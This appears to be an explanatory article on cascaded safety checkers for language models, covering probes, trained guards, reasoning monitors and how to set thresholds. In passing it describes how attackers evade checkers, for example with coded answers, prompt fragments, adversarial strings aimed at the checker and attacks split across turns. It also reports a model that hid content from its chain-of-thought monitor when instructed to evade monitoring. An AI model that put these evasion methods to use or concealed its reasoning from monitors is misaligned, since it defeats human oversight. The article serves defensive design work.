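# Generate-then-check safety cascades in deployed language models: design, costs and failure modes

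## What a generate-then-check cascade is and where the idea came from

A large language model is a program that writes text in answer to a prompt, the question or instruction that a user types. It writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The strongest models can give real help to someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and a few users want that help. Developers therefore run a second system that checks each answer for harm, either once the answer is complete or while the user is reading it, and that can stop the answer.

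The model that writes the answer is the generator. Any system that judges the answer, alone or with its prompt, is a checker. The best checkers are often language models themselves, which makes them expensive to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. OpenAI similarly warned that gpt-oss-safeguard, a checker it published in October 2025 that reasons from a written policy to a verdict, "can be time and compute-intensive". Nearly all of the money spent on checking would go on harmless conversations. A cascade avoids most of this expense by putting checkers in sequence, so that a cheap one judges everything and passes only the suspicious cases to a more expensive one.

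### One request, from prompt to release

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built around its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Suppose a pharmacology student asks that model why atropine works against nerve-agent poisoning.

As the generator writes, the first checker keeps updating a score for how harmful the exchange looks so far. This checker is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations (the intermediate numbers used to compute the next token) instead of its text. The generator produces those numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. If the score stays below the threshold for flagging the exchange, the answer goes out without further checks.

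A question about nerve agents may well push the score over the threshold. The exchange then goes to a second checker, fine-tuned by Anthropic from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores the prompt and answer together. The system releases the answer or intervenes based on a weighted average of the two scores, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the second checker. The second checker should classify the student's question as ordinary pharmacology, and the answer should continue.

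Anthropic ran this cascade on live traffic through December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which recorded the verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second checker, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe escalated were cleared. That many false alarms would be a serious problem if the system refused users based on the probe alone, but they are acceptable in a cascade because each escalation takes only a little compute and the user never notices it. Cunningham and colleagues' central argument for the design is that a weak checker that takes little compute is good enough for the first stage, as long as it escalates and does not refuse.

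First stages differ in what they detect. The probe detects signs of an attempt to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's two-tier system for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues quote it, begins with "a fast, topical classifier" that only checks whether the content is about biology.

Cascades also differ in how they intervene. The system can refuse, cut off a half-written answer, or use a fallback, which means handing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, whose flagged biology requests go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also bills a blocked request differently depending on whether the block came before or after the answer began.

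### Prompt filters, trained refusals and second drafts

Three other safeguards do similar work, and most deployed products combine them with a cascade.

A prompt filter judges the request before the generator answers. The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Google's Gemini models read only the prompt and check it for requests for help with cyberattacks. Blocking a request at this stage prevents any harmful text and saves the compute needed to write it. But a prompt does not always reveal what the answer will contain. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could scatter fragments of a request through innocent-looking material, and that the harm often became detectable only once the model had begun to respond. The two designs can overlap, as in Anthropic's checker, which first scores the prompt by itself and then keeps scoring as the answer grows.

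Refusal training changes the generator itself so that it declines harmful requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats this as one layer among several, alongside classifiers that run during the conversation and offline detection afterwards. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other layers would still have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, to measure refusal training on its own.

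One practical advantage of a checker is that its operator can repair it separately from the model that generates the text. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that within about two weeks the company trained an improved classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine coding more often. Trained refusals are harder to adjust, though this is changing. OpenAI, for example, has trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that it considers high-risk.

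The last alternative is to ask the generator to reread its draft and correct it. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, are trained to do something similar. According to OpenAI, they learn to refine their thinking and recognise their mistakes. Rereading can improve an answer, but whatever in the prompt misled the model the first time is still in its context when it rereads. A separate checker need not have this weakness. Rereading also produces no independent score that an operator could log, audit or set a threshold on.

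### Counting the errors

Suppose 100,000 exchanges pass through a single checker, and careful reviewers then determine the correct verdict for each one. The numbers below are invented, but their proportions are fairly realistic.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is 0.1%. The checker flagged 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges, so its recall is 90%, and the other ten are misses. The 999 harmless exchanges it flagged are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless traffic that was flagged, which is 1%. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that was flagged, which is about 1.1%. Lowering the threshold moves exchanges from "passed" to "flagged" in both rows, so recall and false alarms rise together.

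Only one flag in twelve is correct, even though the checker wrongly flags just one harmless exchange in a hundred. The base rate of harm is low, with 999 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so even a small error rate on harmless exchanges produces far more false alarms than true detections. For the same reason, the flag rate and the false-alarm rate are nearly equal. Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05% therefore means that its false-alarm rate is at most about 0.05%. The flag rate doesn't measure recall, since a checker that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss every harmful exchange.

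All these figures also depend on a decision about what counts as harmful. Fable 5 deliberately hands virology and toxicology questions to a weaker model because Anthropic classes them as dual-use. The policy is working as intended when a vaccine researcher loses access this way, even if it feels like a false alarm. Anthropic also causes some false alarms deliberately, by setting its classifiers to flag some requests that it knows are probably benign. This "safety margin" makes the classifiers less likely to miss real harm.

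### Faces: the product rule

The modern form of the cascade comes from computer vision. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a detector designed to find faces in photographs fast enough for live video. It slides a small window over the image at many positions and sizes and decides whether each window contains a face. The test images held 507 faces and produced about 75 million windows, so almost all the work consists of rejecting windows that contain no face.

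Their solution was to reject many windows with very little computation. The first classifier in the chain compares the brightness of a few rectangles, because the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. This takes about 60 processor instructions. With the threshold set low enough, it passed every face in the validation set and 40% of the windows without one. The detector discards rejected windows permanently and sends the rest to a slightly more complex classifier, then to another, through 38 stages in all. Viola and Jones did not claim to have invented prescreening, and they cite an earlier face detector by Henry Rowley and colleagues in which a fast neural network picked out candidates for a slower one.

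In the longer journal version of 2004, *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, Viola and Jones give the arithmetic. If stage *i* detects a share dᵢ of the faces that reach it and wrongly passes a share fᵢ of the non-faces that reach it, a cascade of K stages has

D = d₁ × d₂ × … × d_K  and  F = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K,

where D is the detection rate of the whole (its recall) and F its false-alarm rate. They take ten stages, each with 99% detection and 30% false alarms. Then D is 0.99¹⁰, about 90%, and F is 0.30¹⁰, about 6 in a million. A classifier that wrongly passes three non-faces in ten is a poor one, yet ten of them in a row make an excellent detector. Detection is much less forgiving. Each stage has to be nearly perfect at it, because losses accumulate and no later stage can recover a face that an earlier one threw away.

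The rule is exact when each stage's rate is measured on the cases that reach it, meaning those that earlier stages passed, whether or not the stages err independently. Multiplying rates measured separately on all traffic assumes that the stages' errors are unrelated, and the result can be far off.

The checker in the table could pass its 1,089 flagged exchanges to a second checker, which also had a false-alarm rate of 1% when its builders tested it alone on all traffic. Multiplying the two rates predicts about ten false alarms among the 99,900 harmless exchanges. But the 999 harmless exchanges that reach the second checker are the chemistry homework and crime fiction that resemble harmful exchanges. If it flags a fifth of them, the cascade produces about 200 false alarms, twenty times the prediction. Multiplying the first checker's 1% by the 20% measured on the harmless exchanges that reach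 the second gives the correct rate of 0.2%.

For recall, the bias can go the other way, and assuming that the checkers' errors are unrelated can make the estimate too low. Suppose the second checker, run alone, also misses ten of the 100 harmful exchanges. The cascade would catch 81 if the two checkers' errors were unrelated, but 90 if both missed the same ten. It can't catch more than 90 in either case, because the first stage passed on only 90.

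Later stages face a harder task, so Viola and Jones trained each new stage using the non-faces that the existing stages had wrongly accepted. In a small experiment, they compared a chain of ten 20-feature classifiers with a single 200-feature classifier. Accuracy was about the same, and the chain ran nearly ten times faster. The full detector contained 6,060 features but evaluated only eight of them per window on average. This speed depends on positive cases being rare, so Viola and Jones's *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* recommends cascades for problems where positive and negative cases are highly unequal in number.

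### Spam: a second stage for accuracy

Building in stages can also reduce errors, not just save time. *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (Yih, Goodman and Hulten, 2006) used two spam classifiers that read the same features and took the same time to run, so the second was no more powerful than the first. The goal was to make fewer errors at the very low false-alarm rates that mail filters need, because losing a real email is much worse than receiving some spam. Standard training optimizes over all mail, including the many obviously good messages, rather than focusing on this range.

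Their method first trains a classifier on all the messages. It then discards every message that this classifier scores as unlikely to be spam, and trains a second classifier on the rest. (A classifier scores its own training examples almost perfectly, so they split the data into ten parts and scored each part with a classifier trained on the other nine.) In use, any message the first stage labels good is accepted, and the second stage decides the rest. The second classifier weights the same words differently. "Unsubscribe" and "click" distinguish spam from personal letters quite well, but they are less informative among suspicious messages, because legitimate newsletters contain them too.

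Yih and his co-authors trained on 765,000 messages that Hotmail volunteers had labelled and tested on 150,000 later ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the two-stage method cut missed spam by about 18% with logistic regression and about 25% with Naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method. Combining the two-stage method with extra weight on good mail during training cut missed spam by a little over 20% and, at some settings, by 40%.

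The volunteers in the study mislabelled roughly 3% of messages, so most apparent false alarms at a rate of 3% or below were labelling errors. Anthropic's flag rate is one-sixtieth of that, and nobody can verify a false-alarm rate that low with labels of Hotmail quality. Yih and colleagues also deliberately gave up on the hardest spam, reasoning that a filter with few false alarms would not catch it anyway. That is sensible for junk mail, but a checker that guards against weapons cannot do the same, because the hardest cases may well come from the most determined attackers.

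### Advertisements: a language model at the end of a funnel

By 2024, the expensive last stage of a cascade could be a language model. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Qiao, Dogra et al., 2024) describes using one to enforce Google's policy against sexual content in image ads. Running the model on every image would have cost too much, so the team started with 400 million images from 30 days of traffic and used cheaper methods to select those that resembled known violations, came from accounts with a record of violations, or scored high on an older classifier. They then removed duplicates and took a varied sample of what remained. About 400,000 images, or 0.1%, reached the language model. The system copied each of the model's verdicts to near-duplicate images, which doubled the number of ads with a violation label.

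The pipeline labelled roughly twice as many images as a non-language-model classifier did, and a higher share of its labels were correct. It also helped remove more than 15% of the views that violating image ads were getting under this policy. Even with doubled recall, the pipeline could still miss many violations. Some are lost because the funnel uses sampling, which drops images because there are too many of them, whereas a cascade in the strict sense drops a case only after a checker has scored it as safe.

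In a follow-up, *Advertiser Content Understanding via LLMs for Google Ads Safety*, Wallace, Dogra and colleagues (2024) used the language model to undo flags. They selected advertisers whose ads the cheaper classifiers had probably flagged too often, and gave the model a profile of each advertiser's products, website and past ads. The model judged 95% of a small hand-reviewed sample correctly. Anthropic's second checker does much the same job when it clears the pharmacology student.

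### What language models change

Much of this design carries over unchanged. Harmful requests are rare, so a first stage that clears 94.5% of traffic saves most of the computation, and later stages don't recheck what it clears. Kramár and colleagues cite Viola and Jones as the source of their design but change one rule. In their cascade, very high probe scores are final as well as very low ones, and the language model judges only the uncertain cases in between.

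Copying verdicts between similar items works poorly for generated answers. A photograph, an email or an advertisement exists before anyone checks it, and the same advertisement turns up repeatedly. A language model writes its answer on demand, usually in words no reviewer has seen before. If the checker stops the answer, the user can rephrase the request and try again a minute later. Wallace and colleagues note that bad advertisers are also persistent, submitting many similar ads in the hope that some get through, but the funnel uses the similarity between those ads to copy verdicts from one to another.

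Chat products also differ from these earlier systems in timing. Google aimed to catch violations before an ad entered the auction for display, and a mail filter can hold a message for a second without anyone minding. Chat products show the answer as the generator writes it, so the checker has to judge unfinished text, and the reader may see harmful words before the checker flags them.

Finally, spam and spam filters come from different makers, whereas Anthropic's second checker belongs to the same family as the model it checks, and the probe reads that model's own activations. This is convenient and keeps costs down, but a gap in training that lets the generator write something harmful may also be present in the checker.

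## Choosing the checker and what it gets to read

A developer can check a generator's answers by asking a language model to judge them, training a separate model as a guard, giving a reasoning model a written policy to apply, or attaching a probe to the generator's activations. These options differ widely in cost and in the access they require. They also differ in what they read, which matters about as much as how capable they are.

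### Asking a model to judge its own answer

Self-checking takes the least work because it needs no training data and no access to the model's internals. The developer passes a finished answer to a fresh copy of the generator and asks whether it is harmful. Phute, Helbling and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LLM Self Defense* on GPT-3.5 and on Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, by inserting each answer into a fixed yes-or-no question. The judging copy was not given the user's prompt, so a prompt that had misled the generator could not mislead the judge directly.

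Phute and colleagues collected 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from each model. GPT-3.5 caught 49 of its own 50 harmful answers and raised no false alarms. When the question of whether the text was harmful came after the text, Llama 2 had the same recall on its own answers but wrongly flagged 9% of its harmless ones and 38% of GPT-3.5's. When the question came first, those false-alarm rates rose to 42% on its own answers and 80% on GPT-3.5's, and it even flagged instructions for opening a spreadsheet. Phute and colleagues think that a model primed to look for harm before reading becomes overcautious.

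The researchers concluded that the method cuts the success of attacks to "virtually 0", but their test was too small to support that. A checker with no false alarms in 50 tries could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 6% (at 95% confidence), over a hundred times the flag rate that Anthropic measured on live traffic. The researchers also hand-picked Llama 2's harmful answers for being explicit, and they attacked only the generator, not the checker. They tried to reproduce a stronger attack, in which an algorithm searches for a string of tokens that makes the generator comply, but could not get it to work.

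*Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on 100 harmful requests with an adversarial string appended. Without a checker, the small open model Vicuna-7B complied 95% of the time and Llama 2 complied 45% of the time. Almost every attack failed when Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 or GPT-4 acted as the checker, whether it read the prompt, the answer or both. Commercial moderation services did much worse. They recognised most of the requests without the string, but with it some services were barely better than no checker.

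This success may come partly from checkers reacting to the strange string itself. When Brown and colleagues appended an optimised string to harmless requests, every checker flagged at least 68% of them, though the checkers flagged almost no harmless requests without the string. A checker that reacts to gibberish will stop this attack but may not stop one written in fluent English.

The defence also weakened when the researchers aimed the string at both the generator and the checker. With Vicuna in both roles, one such attack succeeded in 57% of cases when the checker read only the prompt, and in 21% when it read the prompt and the answer. When the string was constructed another way, the rates were 59% and 49%. No more than 10% of the attacks got past GPT-4 when it read both the prompt and the answer. All of these rates are still well below the 95% for an unguarded Vicuna.

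Later work at Anthropic favoured trained checkers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, compared three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a pair of classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompted version gave its verdict immediately, one reasoned in writing first, and one had 32 worked examples. The trained pair let through fewer jailbreaks than any of them, refused fewer harmless conversations and cost less. Anthropic was testing its own product and set the classifiers' thresholds using its own collection of jailbreaks. This may make the classifiers look somewhat better than they are, but it doesn't affect the difference in cost.

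Training a model to check text does not always make it a better checker, however. Meta made its guard model, Llama Guard 2, by training Llama 3 to recognise unsafe text, but in Brown and colleagues' tests it did significantly worse on attacked answers than plain Llama 3. They suspect that the training made it worse at handling unnatural-looking text. The two results are compatible if the training data is what matters, and Anthropic's data contained many disguised requests.

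### Training a guard from written rules

Anthropic's list of rules, which it calls a constitution, contains categories of content to block, such as acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and categories to allow, such as high-school chemistry and common medicines. The version for chemical weapons lists even fake IDs and ransomware as allowed, because this classifier only has to recognise one hazard.

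Language models then turn the rules into training examples. Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse, to write requests in every category and both harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed accidental refusals. The team translated and paraphrased the examples, applied known jailbreak techniques to them, and had a model devise further attacks. They added harmless conversations from contractors to reduce false alarms. Finally, they fine-tuned one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge answers.

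This procedure is attractive mainly because the guard is easy to update. When attackers find a gap, the team can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the guard without first collecting real attacks by hand. Refining the list of allowed content reduced false alarms, and leaving the list out also made the classifiers less robust to attack.

Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a product. An improved version used a longer list of harmless content. Without classifiers, 86% of jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded. With the improved version, 4.4% did, according to DeepLearning.AI's news item *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks*.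 This version raised the share of conversations refused on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%.

These figures come from a narrow test. The jailbreaks targeted ten questions about chemical weapons, and software composed them from known techniques, so the 4.4% figure doesn't show how well a patient human attacker would do. The increase in refusals amounts to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Refusals rose more sharply for questions about chemistry, and the people who ask those questions are the users a chemistry filter is most likely to annoy.

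In a sample of exchanges from Claude.ai, the average prompt was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600. If writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, the generator costs 19,300 + 5 × 600 = 22,300 units per exchange. A checker of the same size that reads everything once and writes almost nothing costs 19,900 units, or 89% as much. If it also reasons in writing, as Sharma and colleagues' chain-of-thought checkers did for about 480 tokens per exchange, it costs 22,300 units, which doubles the total cost. Claude 3.5 Haiku costs roughly a quarter as much as Sonnet, which brings the 89% down to about the reported overhead.

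Almost all of that money pays for reading prompts, so a developer might wonder whether the checker needs to see them.

### Answers that depend on the question

The meaning of an answer often depends on the question. "Yes, but double the amount and keep it cold" could be advice about bread dough or about a nerve agent, and a checker that reads only those words can't tell which. An attacker can create this ambiguity by having the generator use innocent names for dangerous chemicals or write the instructions as a riddle. The answer then looks like a recipe or a poem to a checker that hasn't seen the prompt.

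In Anthropic's original design, one classifier read the prompt and the other read the answer. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, 14% of attacks succeeded against refusal training alone, 2% succeeded once the prompt classifier was added, and 0.5% succeeded with both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues foresaw that attackers might ask for coded answers, so they trained the prompt classifier to block such requests. But if an attacker disguised the request well enough to get past the prompt classifier, the answer classifier had no key to the code. Cunningham and colleagues later found attacks that exploited this gap.

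Their remedy was the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt along with the answer it scores. It was easy to build because the existing prompt classifier performed well in the new role without any special training. In red-teaming, it had less than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the pair of classifiers it replaced. It also refused about half as much live traffic (0.038% against 0.073%), perhaps because the prompt can show that a suspicious-looking answer is harmless.

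The exchange classifier uses about 50% more compute than the pair, mostly because Anthropic now has a Haiku-sized model read the answer, where it previously used a smaller one. The extra context adds very little because the system stores its processing of the prompt instead of rereading 19,000 tokens each time the generator adds a few more.

Showing the checker the prompt is risky because it exposes the checker to the attacker's own words. Brown and colleagues thought that an answer-only checker might be harder to attack for this reason, but an attacker can still try to get the generator to repeat text aimed at the checker. Anthropic's results suggest that the benefit of context outweighs the risk when people write their own attacks, but they don't establish whether this holds for the machine-optimised strings that Brown and colleagues studied. An operator worried about both kinds of attack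 can pay to run an answer-only checker alongside an exchange classifier.

### Reading the generator's activations

An activation probe is an exchange classifier that doesn't have to process the text itself. It uses the generator's activations, which at each token depend on the prompt and the answer so far.

The simplest version, which Cunningham and colleagues took as their starting point, is a linear formula:

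p(harmful | x₁, …, x_t) = σ(Wᵀψ_t + b)

The tokens so far are x₁ to x_t, and ψ_t is the list of activations at the latest token. W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this total into a probability. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives about 95%.

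To show how little compute this takes, they consider a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, which they take to have 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. The probe has about 188,000 weights, each needing one multiplication and one addition, so it performs about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate checker such as Gemma 3 4B, with about 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. A probe several times larger would still take almost no compute.

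The probe also detected harm well when Cunningham and colleagues tested it on about 7,000 recorded exchanges in which people tried to extract dangerous information from a model. With thresholds set so that every checker refused the same share of ordinary conversations, the probe beat a small trained classifier and almost matched a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It missed about 1.4% of attacks when it read every layer, and more when it read fewer. Because the attacks were recordings, attackers could not adapt to the probe, so the live red-teaming of the full system is better evidence of resistance to attack.

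The probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the trained classifiers did, but this matters less in a first stage that only escalates. The probe also has the advantage of sharing fewer mistakes with a text-reading checker than two text-reading checkers share with each other.

A probe reads the generator's activations, which only someone who runs the generator can do, so a company that rents a model through an API can't use one. The probe's weights fit one particular generator, so a new model needs a new probe. Training the probe also requires labelled exchanges. Anthropic reused the training data for its text classifiers and took the labels from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although the labels from its synthetic data worked about as well. In practice, a developer has to do much of the work of building a guard before it can train a probe, even though the probe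 then adds almost no compute.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

A probe gives a score without an explanation, and a trained guard must be retrained to change its rules. A reasoning model can apply a written policy to each case and identify which part of the policy the answer violates. This reasoning takes time and computation, so OpenAI uses a model that needs less computation to decide when to run the reasoning model.

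OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier system originally built for the company's ChatGPT agent. A topic classifier passes anything about biology to a reasoning monitor, which decides where the answer falls in OpenAI's taxonomy of biological threats. One category covers weaponisation, which has hardly any legitimate use. Another, high-risk dual use, covers detailed help with modifying or growing a self-replicating agent, which could serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. General scientific explanations count as low-risk. The system examines user messages, calls to external tools and final answers, and blocks whatever the policy forbids.

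The pharmacology student's question about atropine would probably go to the monitor only because of its subject, as would every biology student's homework. The monitor should then class the answer as a general explanation and release it.

The topic classifier found 96.0% of biology-related conversations (its recall), and 73.7% of its flags were correct (its precision). OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard material, including borderline cases and jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and measured a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. If half of those test cases were harmful, the monitor wrongly flagged about 46% of the harmless ones. OpenAI accepted these false flags because it preferred unnecessary blocks to missed harm. Multiplying the two recalls would not give the recall of the whole system, because OpenAI tested the monitor on hand-picked hard cases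 rather than on the conversations that the topic classifier passes to it.

OpenAI reviewed 60 jailbreaks of GPT-5's reasoning model that outside testers had submitted on a public red-teaming platform, and judged that the monitor would have blocked 58. It attributed the other two to grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute, which had access to the monitor's design and reasoning, found several ways past the model's own refusals. The monitor flagged the output of most of these jailbreaks, but one got through every layer.

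OpenAI had expanded the system by the time it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A common monitor design now covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and it escalates riskier cyber content for deeper review. OpenAI has also added activation classifiers, first deployed with GPT-5.6 Sol, which use the generator's internals as an early warning, as Anthropic does. When they indicate that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the text being sent to the user while a separate check runs.

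Astra's safeguards also examine more than a single exchange. A user can divide a cyberattack into steps that each look permissible, and a classifier that checks one exchange at a time will miss the attack if every exchange is innocent by itself. OpenAI therefore gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high-risk. Another monitor checks for actions the user did not authorise, such as deleting data, and reads the model's chain of thought along with the actions and the conversation. Some API requests carry no identifier linking them to earlier ones, so related steps can't always be connected.

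The chain of thought is also fallible evidence. OpenAI found that Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating content. When instructed to evade monitoring in tests, Astra sometimes succeeded. A checker that relies on the chain of thought may therefore become less effective as generators improve, even if nobody changes the checker.

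### Matching the checker to the job

The choice of checker usually depends first on the developer's access to the model and training data, and then on accuracy. A small company that rents its model can prompt a model to act as the checker or use an existing guard, and should measure false alarms on its own traffic before trusting either. A developer with training data can fine-tune a guard. When Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of Claude 3 Sonnet on the same data, the larger classifiers were consistently more robust. The costs in the table are relative to running the generator and assume that the checker runs on all traffic, though in a cascade the more expensive checkers seldom do.

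| Situation | Suitable checker | What it should read | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype or low traffic, with no training data | Prompted language model | Prompt and answer | About 90% if it is as large as the generator | False alarms vary greatly with the model and the wording |
| High traffic and a stable list of forbidden content | Trained guard | Prompt and answer together | About 24% for Anthropic's original pair, more for an exchange classifier | New rules or new attacks require more training |
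| Continuous screening of a model that the operator runs itself | Activation probe | Activations, which reflect the whole exchange so far | Close to zero | Each generator needs its own probe, and harmless science sets it off |
| A few suspicious cases under a detailed or changing policy | Reasoning model | Policy, prompt and answer | About 100% if it is as large as the generator | Slow, with many false alarms on borderline cases |
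| An agent that uses tools over many steps | Reasoning model, with a probe where possible | Conversation, actions and chain of thought | High, and it grows with the length of the task | Harmful actions can happen before it intervenes |

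## Setting the threshold: what false alarms cost ordinary users

The operator of any checker must decide how high its score has to be before the system intervenes. A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also raises more false alarms, so the operator is deciding how much trouble to cause innocent users for each harmful answer it stops.

### Ten million exchanges a day

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful, and its checker has a recall of 95%, so it catches 95 harmful exchanges and misses five. These numbers are invented, but the two false-alarm rates in the table are close to figures Anthropic has reported. Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, and Cunningham and colleagues' later cascade flagged 0.05% of live traffic.

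| False-alarm rate | Wrongful flags per day | Correct flags per day | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 38,000 | 95 | 0.25%, or 1 in 401 |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 |

The better checker wrongly flags 33,000 fewer exchanges a day, but about 98% of its flags are still wrong. Perfect recall would barely lower that share, because it would add only five correct flags. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 harmless exchanges.

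The cause is again the low base rate. The first checker flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 0.38% of harmless ones, so a flag is 250 times as likely if the exchange is harmful. But the odds of harm before the flag were 1 to 100,000, and multiplying them by 250 raises them only to 1 to 400. A flag from the second checker multiplies the same starting odds by 1,900, which raises them to about 1 to 53.

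### How sure the checker has to be

Whether 400 wrongful flags for every correct one are too many depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the checker has read. Let C_false be the cost of stopping a harmless exchange and C_miss the cost of letting a harmful one through, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

If the operator flags the exchange, it makes an error with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it lets the exchange pass, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

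(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag anything more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the operator should flag anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The ratio may be much higher when weapons are involved, so it can be reasonable to stop an exchange that is almost certainly innocent.

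The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm to justify an operator's behaviour. Acting on the first checker's flags is worthwhile on average only if a miss is at least 400 times as bad as a false alarm. For the second checker, the threshold is 53 times. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad should run the second checker, but would do better with no checker than with the first.

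These ratios are averages over all flagged exchanges, some of which are obviously harmful. Moving the threshold affects only the exchanges that score near it, which are less likely to be harmful than the others flagged. A checker can therefore be well worth running even if its threshold is too low. Operators can test for this by lowering the threshold slightly and counting the extra false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught.

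The rule uses p, but a checker's score is usually not p. A checker trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives scores that would be correct if half of all exchanges were harmful. On the example service, a score of 50% from such a checker would correspond to a true probability of about 1 in 100,000, and a true probability of 1 in 401 would correspond to a score of about 99.6%. Applying the rule directly to the raw scores would therefore flag far too many exchanges.

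The costs are harder to estimate than the probability. C_false depends on what the system does after a flag, since an answer from a weaker model harms the user less than a refusal. C_miss is the harm from an attack multiplied by the chance that the answer leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Many people who obtain a dangerous answer will do nothing with it, and others could have found it elsewhere.

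Suppose a wrongful flag wastes five dollars' worth of a user's time. At 400 to 1, the first checker is worth using if a miss costs at least $2,000 on average. If the attack in question would do $100 billion of damage, it is enough that one miss in 50 million leads to such an attack. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so the rule can't settle the right threshold. It does show that people who disagree about the threshold must disagree about one of these estimates, such as the cost of a wrongful flag or the chance that a miss leads to an attack.

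### Google's weights for the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues set the thresholds for their Gemini probes by minimizing a weighted average of several error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts, 5 to the share of attacks missed, and 2 to the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. These questions look like attacks, such as a request to explain how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax worked. The researchers wanted almost never to flag an ordinary prompt, but they thought it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally.

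The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses apply to rates, not to single exchanges, so they don't make one false alarm ten times as bad as one miss. On the example service, one percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is a single exchange. The weights therefore make 100,000 wrongful flags as bad as ten misses, or 10,000 wrongful flags as bad as one miss. This ratio depends on the share of traffic that is harmful, so it can change when another service borrows the weights. If 0.1% of traffic were harmful, for example, one miss would be as bad as only about 100 wrongful flags.

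Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. This led to fewer false alarms, but they found the miss rates extremely high and raised the weight to 5. The table shows the effect of this change on the probe design they chose for further experiments.

| Error rate on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on short ordinary prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short harmless security questions | 2.0% | 6.7% |
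| False alarms on longer harmless security conversations | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Misses on short attacks | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 39.4% | 26.3% |

If the example service had the error rates for short prompts, the change would add 49,000 wrongful flags a day and catch eight more of the 100 attacks. That is about 6,000 wrongful flags for each extra attack caught, although the average over all the probe's flags would be under 800. An operator who looked only at the average would greatly underestimate how many wrongful flags the stricter setting adds per extra catch. The 6,000 is at least consistent with the researchers' stated preferences, since at this base rate the two sets of weights imply ratios of 2,000 to 1 and 10,000 to 1.

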